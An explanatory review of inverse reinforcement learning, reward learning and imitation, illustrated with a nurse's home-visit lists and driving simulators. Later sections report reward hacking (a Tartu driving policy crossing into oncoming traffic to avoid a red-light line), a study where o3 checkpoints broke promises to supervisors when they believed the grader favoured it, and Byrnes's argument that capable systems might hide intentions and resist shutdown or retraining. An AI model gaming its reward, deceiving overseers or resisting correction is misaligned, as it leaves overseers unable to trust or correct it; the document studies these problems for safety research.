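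*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method of this kind for tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to say exactly how they trade one aim against another. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights. A program that matches the nurse's totals therefore does as well as the nurse by the nurse's own standard, even if it never finds the true weights, though it would need them to do better. The features must also include everything the nurse cares about, and the files leave some of that out, such as the widower's flat voice.

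The method takes more work than cloning because each new guess at the weights creates another reinforcement learning problem. Solving each one requires a simulator or trials on real patients.

### Allowing for inconsistent experts

Some early methods looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Real demonstrations are noisy, so a few odd Mondays could distort the answer. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the expert usually, but not always, picks the better option:

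probability of a run ∝ exp(total reward).

When choosing between two patients, the nurse picks the more valuable visit 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 90% of the time if it is worth 2.2 more. The program can therefore infer how strong the nurse's preference is from how often the nurse makes each choice.

Entropy measures randomness. Many policies might match the nurse's average features, and this method selects the most random of them to avoid adding preferences the records don't support. It changes each weight in proportion to the nurse's average for that feature minus the learner's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described the "causal" version as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. In that version, a decision can depend only on what the expert already knew, not on next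 week's admissions.

### A critic in place of a formula

Engineers can also avoid choosing features by hand. They train a second network, the critic, to tell the expert's decisions from the learner's, and reward the learner for decisions that the critic attributes to the expert. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. A common choice of reward is

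reward = log D − log(1 − D),

where D is the critic's estimate of the probability that a decision came from the expert. A decision with D = 0.8 earns about 1.4, one with D = 0.5 earns nothing, and one with D = 0.2 loses 1.4. The critic and the learner take turns to train until the critic can only guess.

Unlike a clone, the learner chooses its own actions during training. If it leaves the man with heart failure unseen for seven weeks, the critic can flag his file as one that the nurse's lists would never produce. The learner then loses reward, even though the records contain no example of what to do about such a delay. But training this way again requires a simulator or real patients.

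The critic can also learn the wrong distinction. If the nurse always writes the names in alphabetical order and the learner doesn't, the critic can tell the two apart by the order alone, without using any information about the patients. And if the learner matches the nurse perfectly, the critic gives every decision a probability of 0.5, so the reward is zero everywhere and the final critic doesn't describe a goal. A 2018 variant gives the critic extra structure so that a reusable reward remains after training.

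### Many goals fit the same lists

Suppose the nurse visits a woman with heart failure who has waited five weeks and whose daughter often complains, but not a healthier man who had a visit last week and never complains. The nurse might want to save the most lives, visit whoever has waited longest, or keep complaints down, and all three goals favour the woman. If the sickest patients also tend to wait longest and complain most, even years of visit lists may not show which goal the nurse has.

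A reward of zero for everything also fits the nurse's choices. Ng and Russell pointed out that every policy is equally good under a constant reward, so the nurse's policy would score no better than one that produced random lists. Their algorithms therefore needed extra rules for choosing among rewards, such as preferring one under which the expert does much better than other policies.

Even a maximum-entropy method with unlimited data can't fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential", which is an arbitrary number Φ(x) attached to each state x. We can replace the reward r with

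r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + γE[Φ(x′)] − Φ(x)

without changing the expert's behaviour. Here x′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Whatever the learner expects to gain on entering a state, it gives back on leaving, so every policy from the same starting point gains or loses the same total.

This is harmless until the effects of actions change, because E[Φ(x′)] depends on what each action currently leads to. Suppose visits keep patients well and phone calls don't. A reward for making visits and a reward for keeping people well might then explain the same lists. If new home monitors made phone calls just as effective, a service using the first reward would still send nurses out, while one using the second could save visits for patients who need them.

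### Is it a goal or a mistake?

So far we have assumed that the nurse chooses well apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is a "planner", meaning everything that turns the reward into decisions, including biases and limited foresight. A pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π, where π is the policy we observe.

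The table gives four pairs that would fit the nurse's lists perfectly. The last column shows what would happen if the service trained a learner to maximise each reward.

| Planner | Reward | A learner that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and writes the nurse's lists | Zero for everything | Could do anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for the nurse's choice, 0 for any other | Copies the nurse |
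| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the nurse's choice, 0 for any other | Avoids the nurse's choices |
| Plans sensibly, with some human biases | Patients' health | Could improve on the nurse |

Any reward fits the nurse's decisions if we choose the right planner, because a planner can ignore its reward. Observing the nurse in more settings doesn't necessarily help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if we can already predict every decision. They also show that, however a learner acts, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half the worst shortfall any policy could have.

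Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. A short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any fitting pair into the nurse's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing both a sensible planner and its reward also adds very little code, and the resulting pair describes a nurse who wants to harm patients but always does the opposite of what would harm them.

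A realistic account would be longer because it would have to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann make this last part of the argument informally and present it as a conjecture. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.

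Nobody would believe in the backwards nurse. People often agree about one another's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. One such assumption, that the nurse is trying to help patients, rules out the absurd pairs.

More ordinary cases remain difficult. For example, the nurse may pass over quiet patients either from caring less about them or from wrongly believing they are well. A learner that adopts the nurse's goal should keep passing them over in the first case and visit them more often in the second.

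### Narrowing the possibilities

One approach is to build what psychologists know about human mistakes into the program that infers the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on simulated people, because a real person's true reward isn't known and the inference couldn't be checked. They tried eight departures from perfect planning, including excessive optimism and short-sightedness. When the program had the correct model of how the person planned, it could infer the reward more accurately from seven of the eight, at least at some strengths, than from a perfectly rational person.

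Mistakes can help because they may reveal preferences that good planning hides. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving examples, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like to go fast. A short-sighted driver who likes to go fast starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who prefers to go slowly doesn't.

However, when the program treated systematic mistakes as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had made no inference at all. Knowing the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength, was better than assuming noise. If the nurse planned too few weeks ahead, the nurse could seem indifferent to whether patients end up in a care home, and a program that assumed perfect planning over several years would learn the wrong goal.

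Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline, which doesn't mean the student wanted to miss it. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed either that the person was close to optimal or that the program knew the person's goal in some tasks. A health service could create tasks with known goals by giving nurses practice cases with a stated objective, then see where they go wrong.

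Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that imitated the person's planning was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit. Better networks might reduce these errors, but the method would still depend on people having similar biases in practice cases and real ones.

Watching the expert in different settings can help a program tell possible goals apart if it has a roughly correct model of how the expert plans. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, under the maximum-entropy assumption, as few as two settings can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The choice of setting can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one setting may not determine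 which reward is right for another.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who picks settings from a limited menu so that each observation rules out as many rewards as possible. The health service already has some variety, because staff sickness might cut one week's visits from 40 to 25. Seeing which 15 patients the nurse then drops would show something about priorities that an ordinary week does not. Planning fictional weeks on paper would add more variety without risk to patients, although people may not choose on paper as they do at work.

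The service can also ask the nurse directly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes methods that keep the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. The service could look for cases where those rewards favor different patients and ask the nurse to choose. For example, should a visit go to a high-risk patient who was seen last week, or to a lower-risk patient who has waited seven weeks? If the nurse chooses the high-risk patient, "longest wait" is no longer a plausible goal. The nurse could also explain why quiet patients rarely make the list, although people don't always know their own reasons.

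These methods don't establish whether the service should adopt the nurse's goal. But a reward with explicit weights might show that one complaint counts as much as three extra weeks of waiting, and managers and patients could then debate that trade-off. They couldn't easily do so with a network trained only to copy the nurse's decisions.

### When judging is easier to learn than doing

Language models often learn better from a reward inferred from an expert's records than from the records themselves, even though the reward can't contain any information about the expert that wasn't in the records. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

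Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. In the direct method, the model learned straight from the pairs. In the two-stage method, a judge learned from the pairs first. The model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the judge's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. Both methods used the same data, starting model and training algorithm. The researchers prove that under ideal conditions, including equally flexible judges and policies, the two methods should give the same result. In practice, the two-stage method did better, and its lead of 10 to 12 percentage points stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

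Their explanation is that a good judge can be simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every junction. A simple judge takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning is then limited to policies that do well under some simple judge, so it is less likely to produce a complicated policy that happens to fit the data.

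If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used summaries of only two words, which allow little planning, and the two-stage method gained about one point at most. Second, they scored summaries by how closely the words matched a particular human-written summary, and the two-stage method gained nothing. To judge well by this measure, a model would effectively have to know the human summary, which it could then just write.

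They also tested several rival explanations. For instance, nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage barely helped, so extra practice doesn't seem to explain the gain. But the experiments covered one main task and used preferences between summaries, not demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations.

By this reasoning, the health service would gain little from inferring a reward to draw up a single Monday list. Once a program can judge how much each visit is worth, it can take the top 40, so judging and choosing are almost the same task. Inferring a reward might help more with planning 26 weeks of visits, which is more like the maze.

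But learning a judge doesn't resolve disagreements between experts. Suppose three nurses rank patients A, B and C. One ranks them ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three nurses rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities. Swamy and colleagues mention such cycles as a reason to develop judges that compare options directly instead of scoring each one.

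### Tests with language models

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that uses expert answers to train a language model as both learner and critic. The learner reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer and an expert's, unlabelled, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The learner earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie.

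The option of a tie keeps the critic useful as the learner improves. In one set-up, the critic earned 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie. A guess earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by declaring a tie when it can't tell the answers apart. With a small model on maths problems, removing this option reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and preventing the critic from reasoning reduced it to 35.9%.

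The researchers used three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of harder maths problems. The third task was writing poetry, which has no correct answer, so they had another model, GPT-5, compare each poem with an expert's. The "true checker" column gives results for ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that marks answers right or wrong.

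| Task and model size | Before training | Imitation | Learned critic | True checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat the expert's, 7 billion parameters | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None available |

The learned critic came close to the true checker on Countdown and recovered more than half of the checker's advantage over imitation on DeepMath. The model trained with the critic also learned to try combinations and backtrack when a total was too high, which the model trained by imitation did not do.

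Part of the improvement probably came from this reasoning, since the imitator learned only the experts' answers. When Cai and colleagues had the original model write reasoning for those answers and trained on both, accuracy rose to 48.6% on DeepMath but fell to 12.5% on Countdown. The critic still did better on both tasks.

The poetry result is the most relevant to unclear objectives but also the hardest to interpret, because GPT-5 judged the poems' literary quality and may favour a style that human readers do not. Even by that measure, the model's poems beat the expert's only one time in four.

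Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to assess written reasoning. They compared their method, R-AIRL, with imitation on three sets of questions: school maths (GSM8K), advanced questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exams (MedReason). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the critic scored only the end of each response. The last column gives the results when the reward was for a correct final answer.

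| Questions | Model | Imitation | Learned reward | True outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
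| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward was far better than imitation on school maths. On the other two sets the differences were small, and Llama did worse with the learned reward on both. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so several of the small gains may be due to chance.

Scoring every word or word fragment, instead of only the end, gave the learner more detailed feedback but made training unstable. This version did worse than imitation in five of the nine cases, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths fell to 38.4%. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, which is an example of over-optimisation.

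The same unstable reward was more useful for choosing between finished answers. When the model that scored 38.4% wrote 16 answers to each question and the critic picked one, accuracy rose to 55.7%. Across all models and versions of the reward, picking answers this way beat picking at random in 26 of 27 cases. A learned reward may therefore be good enough to select from a few options even when it isn't safe to train on.

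To stop R-AIRL's critic from merely recognising the expert's writing style, Fanconi and colleagues labelled the learner's response good if its final answer matched the expert's and bad if it didn't. Without these labels, a smaller model's accuracy on school maths fell from 56% to 31%. On questions with one right answer, agreement with a reliable expert is almost the same as a true outcome reward. But the health service has no single right Monday list, so labels like these would push the learner back towards copying the nurse.

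## What goes wrong when a learner is given a substitute for the objective?

A health service that can't measure everything it wants from home visits has to reward something it can measure, called a **proxy reward**. Suppose it rewards fewer emergency admissions. This looks reasonable in the nurse's records, where good visiting tends to go with fewer admissions. But a visit that eases a dying patient's pain may not prevent an admission. A learner with 40 visits to allocate would move them to patients whose admissions it could prevent, so admissions would fall while dying patients went without care.

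**Reward hacking** means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. A learner can do this without any trickery if the score leaves something out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that when resources are limited, maximising a score that covers only some of what matters can be arbitrarily bad for the rest.

### Why optimisation finds the gap

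Suppose a program generates many visiting plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. If each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and the two vary equally, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real and half is lucky error. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the top-scoring of 100 plans would look about 3.5 better than average but be only 1.8 better. Comparing more plans would still improve the choice, but by less than the rise in scores.

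Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 plans in every 1,000, but the other plan exploits a flaw that gives it the highest score, even though it is actually five units worse than average.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a flawed plan | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

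The score is equally accurate in every row, but a learner that optimises it heavily will usually find the flaw, which light optimisation rarely exposes. Checking a proxy against ordinary cases is therefore a poor way to predict how it will perform once a learner starts maximising it.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Developers often get the reward from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

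They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as a policy π moves away from the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)).

If the original policy gave an answer one time in 1,000 and the new one always gives it, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

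picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's flaws worsen them later. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the first curve would peak at a gold reward of 1.25 when d is 2.5, and fall back to zero when d is 5. The proxy score would keep rising, so someone watching only that score would not see the decline.

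Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory. But the first formula, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the training reward the further the policy moves from the original. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

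Later work shows that training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

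average gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner has no evidence about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so even a learner that interprets the data perfectly can't gain more than that.

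Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant to every question, doubling the maximum gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons. The formula also suggests optimising only until K is around log(pM), since raising K much further adds risk without increasing the possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. The preferences again came from a model instead of people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without running reinforcement learning. Their bound limits how much a learner can gain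 but not how much harm a flawed proxy can do.

### Hand-written rewards for driving

Designers can also write the reward themselves, and self-play driving shows how much work that takes. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each world, all controlled by the same network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km.

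The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward progress, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and time taken. The researchers write that they did not "design delicate reward terms", but their appendix describes several careful adjustments. For instance, the small penalty for time taken switches off when a vehicle is stationary, which makes drivers more willing to wait at junctions.

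Red lights needed a different fix, because later rewards usually count for less. Suppose reaching the destination is worth 1, each second of delay cuts that by 1%, and running a red light subtracts 0.5. The driver will wait ten seconds, which loses only about 0.1, but will run the light rather than wait two minutes, which loses 0.7. Gigaflow's designers avoided this by capping red lights at ten seconds during training, and found that the drivers still waited at longer lights in later tests. The designers had to foresee or notice the problem first, and they could solve it by changing the simulated world, whereas a health service can't change its patients that way.

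Each simulated driver also had its own random weights for the reward terms. Some drove cautiously and others ran lights, so the policy had to handle both. The researchers could then choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. This could help when people disagree about an objective. A health service with a good simulator could train one policy across many weightings of admissions, waiting times and end-of-life care. Managers and patients could then compare the resulting lists, although they could only adjust terms that somebody had thought to include.

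Gigaflow beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks that define good driving differently. One penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while another ignores red lights and rewards forward progress. The policy also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but this was in Gigaflow's own simulator, with less random noise than in training and with weights that made every road user put safety first. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because these drivers share real roads with people who have other priorities.

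### The attempt to follow Gigaflow in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach, hoping eventually to use it to drive a real car in the city. They trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu with rewards modelled on Gigaflow's. On one set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator, the policies scored 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

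Reward hacking caused part of the gap. The team's simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. One of the policies learned to drive around the line by moving into the oncoming lane. The reward did not penalise this, although in traffic it is more dangerous than running the light.

The researchers inspected 110 of that policy's red-light violations and found this trick in about 16% of them. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator allowed this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction. Most of the violations therefore occurred because the two simulators define the same rule differently.

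The reward had no term for stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it stopped for other traffic but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team also repeated 63 junction encounters with the stop lines hidden. The cars' behaviour changed in only one, so the policy seems to have ignored the lines.

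Other parts of the gap had little to do with the reward. The cars often left the planned route, especially when stopped traffic blocked the way, and sometimes got stuck in tight turns. Gigaflow had trained on variants of CARLA's maps, which were new to the Tartu policies. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Their inputs also left out objects such as light poles, which the cars sometimes hit.

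As far as the Tartu team could tell, Gigaflow had modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights. A learner therefore won't necessarily exploit a gap in its reward, and nobody has explained why the Tartu policy did when Gigaflow's apparently didn't. The oncoming-lane trick is easy to penalise now that someone has seen it. Failure to give way is harder to penalise, because the researchers haven't found a general way to detect automatically whether a driver has yielded. They suggest adding human driving data for such cases, as in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

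### Letting people steer the reward

Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience depends on measured rewards, and their 2025 essay proposes a way to choose them. A person states a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the person's feedback on how satisfied they are gradually changes the combination. This takes only a small amount of human feedback, while the agent trains on a large number of measurements.

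Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step. If a system told to make paperclips began using too many resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did serious harm. People already revise the targets they set for one another when somebody games them. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, so the system might still pursue something people don't want.

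Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, objects that the proposal doesn't solve the central problem. A powerful system that maximised fitness readings might force its user to exercise. Feedback can switch the reward to a different mixture of measurements, but Byrnes expects every available mixture to produce dangerous behaviour if a capable enough system maximises it.

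Byrnes also doubts that developers will always be able to correct a system. Today, when they notice bad behaviour, they change the reward or the training environment and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but a system that plans well enough would treat being switched off or retrained as an obstacle to its plan, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Even a good reward might not be enough, because a system can learn to pursue something other than its reward, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug that they know they would enjoy.

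One reply is that developers must reduce reward hacking anyway, since a system that cheats at its work is hard to sell. That gives them a reason to fix the cheating they can detect, but less reason to look for the rest. Developers could also reward only short-term results, so that a system gains little from elaborate plans. Byrnes thinks this would also sacrifice the long-term planning that makes learning from experience attractive. Byrnes expects that a solution exists, partly because some very capable people also have good values, but says nobody has found it yet.

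Byrnes's warning about resistance applies to systems far more capable than a program that drafts a weekly visiting list. Managers could switch that program off or change its reward whenever they liked, but they would have difficulty knowing when to do so. If they changed the reward in response to complaints, the patients who phone would have the most influence, and the quiet patients whom the nurse overlooks would have the least.

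### When models learn what the grader wants

Correction also assumes that training changes what a system is trying to do, and not just what it believes will earn a reward. When the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards what developers want, a model will behave the same whether it cares about the reward or about what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two apart by studying whether language models act on their beliefs about the grader.

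The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise at two points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model.

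| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards task completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so beliefs about the grader affected the later version much more. Before it saw any of the documents, the later version already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Its honesty seems to have depended on thinking that honesty would score well.

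On average across 14 coding tests, later versions again sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The conflict was often over something trivial, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the models' responses changed much less over the run.

This run aimed only to improve capabilities and had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would reliably solve the problem. A model that tries to satisfy its grader can pass an honesty test because it predicts that honesty will score well, and training it on more such tests may only make it better at predicting what graders reward.

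### The safety case for imitation

A pure imitator has no reward to exploit. If the nurse would never abandon dying patients to reduce admissions, a good copy of the nurse shouldn't either. But the copy has to avoid compounding errors while it is still learning.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a guarantee based on this idea. The imitator keeps many possible models of the expert and updates the probability of each as it observes the expert. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model assigns to it. Suppose three credible models of the nurse give a 90%, 80% and 60% chance of visiting a certain patient, and so a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of not visiting. The imitator visits with probability 60% and doesn't visit with probability 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks the nurse to decide.

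If one of the credible models is correct, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the nurse would. The action's total probability can be higher only because the nurse may also choose it in the cases the imitator refers. In this example, an action that the nurse would take 1% of the time can have a total probability of at most 1.3%. As the models come to agree, the imitator asks less and less often. The researchers prove that if an event would be unlikely with the expert in charge throughout, it stays unlikely with the imitator, up to a calculable limit. Unlike most earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't assume that the learner can start again after a disaster.

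One illustration of the method is a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to demanding clients. Over 20 runs of about 33,000 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times and never lost a client. But the imitator had a list of about half a million possible experts that included the right one. Real experts are much harder to list, especially when they use information missing from the files.

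The guarantee also covers only harms that were unlikely with the expert in charge, so it doesn't protect the quiet patients the nurse already overlooks.

Imitators that don't ask an expert for help struggle in unfamiliar situations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a behaviour clone that failed to respond properly when the car ahead slowed to a stop, because the moments before a stop were rare in its training data. A policy trained with self-play slowed down and steered around the stopped car. On a more realistic test, the self-play approach scored 14.6 points higher than cloning. That approach was a form of DAgger, so the policy still learned from a teacher's answers, but in situations created by self-play. The result counts against relying on fixed records more than against imitation itself. Asking for help also takes time, and while a nurse can answer a question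 about Monday's list before the visits begin, there is no time to consult an expert when a car is about to hit something.

### Adding reinforcement learning to an imitator

The safety case for imitation also depends on developers being content with an imitator's performance. They usually want better, so they add reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the result close to the imitator, as developers of leading language models do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained this way can lose much of the safety that imitation provided.

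They argue that in a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the expert would never take, so it assigns them a small probability. Suppose the health service introduces home monitors, which the nurse's records don't cover. The clone might assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the nurse ending visits to everybody with a monitor. If ending those visits improves the reward, a reinforcement learner can adopt that rule for a KL penalty of about 6.9. Continuing to follow the rule then adds almost nothing to the penalty, because after several weeks without such visits, the clone assigns a high probability to the visits not resuming.

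Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator. After a simple event happens for the first time, some policy can earn close to the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, however safe the expert was. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but only extremely slowly.

They then tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral, which wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for positive feeling in the student's replies. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Silence was unlikely at first, but once it had begun, the original model was also likely to continue it.

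This happened even when the researchers limited the KL divergence to 10 for a whole conversation. That is a seemingly small difference, at which the original model could have produced the new teacher's behaviour by chance about once in 22,000 conversations. When another model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher 85% of the time, and 89% of the time when the limit was 20. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so behaviour can change completely even when the average divergence per word is small.

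The researchers recommend staying close to the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the correct model remains credible, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does, so a policy that stays close to it must also stay close to the expert. Such a policy cannot take an action that the expert would never take, but this would also rule out some good strategies. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model.

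## Does self-play learn to work with people, and how much human data does it need?

A policy can work perfectly with copies of itself and badly with people. This hardly matters in chess, because the minimax guarantee holds against any opponent, including people. The guarantee doesn't extend to tasks that require cooperation, such as driving in traffic or running a health service, and more self-play doesn't provide it.

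### Which side of the road?

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and score 1 each. Otherwise they crash and score 0. Either convention is an equilibrium, since neither driver gains by switching alone. Self-play settles on one side by chance and scores 1 either way. But if half the training runs settle on the left and half on the right, about half of the pairs of drivers from different runs will crash.

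*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses an equivalent game, in which two agents each send one of two symbols and score only if the symbols match. Every training run looks perfect, so the average score doesn't show that agents from different runs may score zero together. The paper recommends checking for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs.

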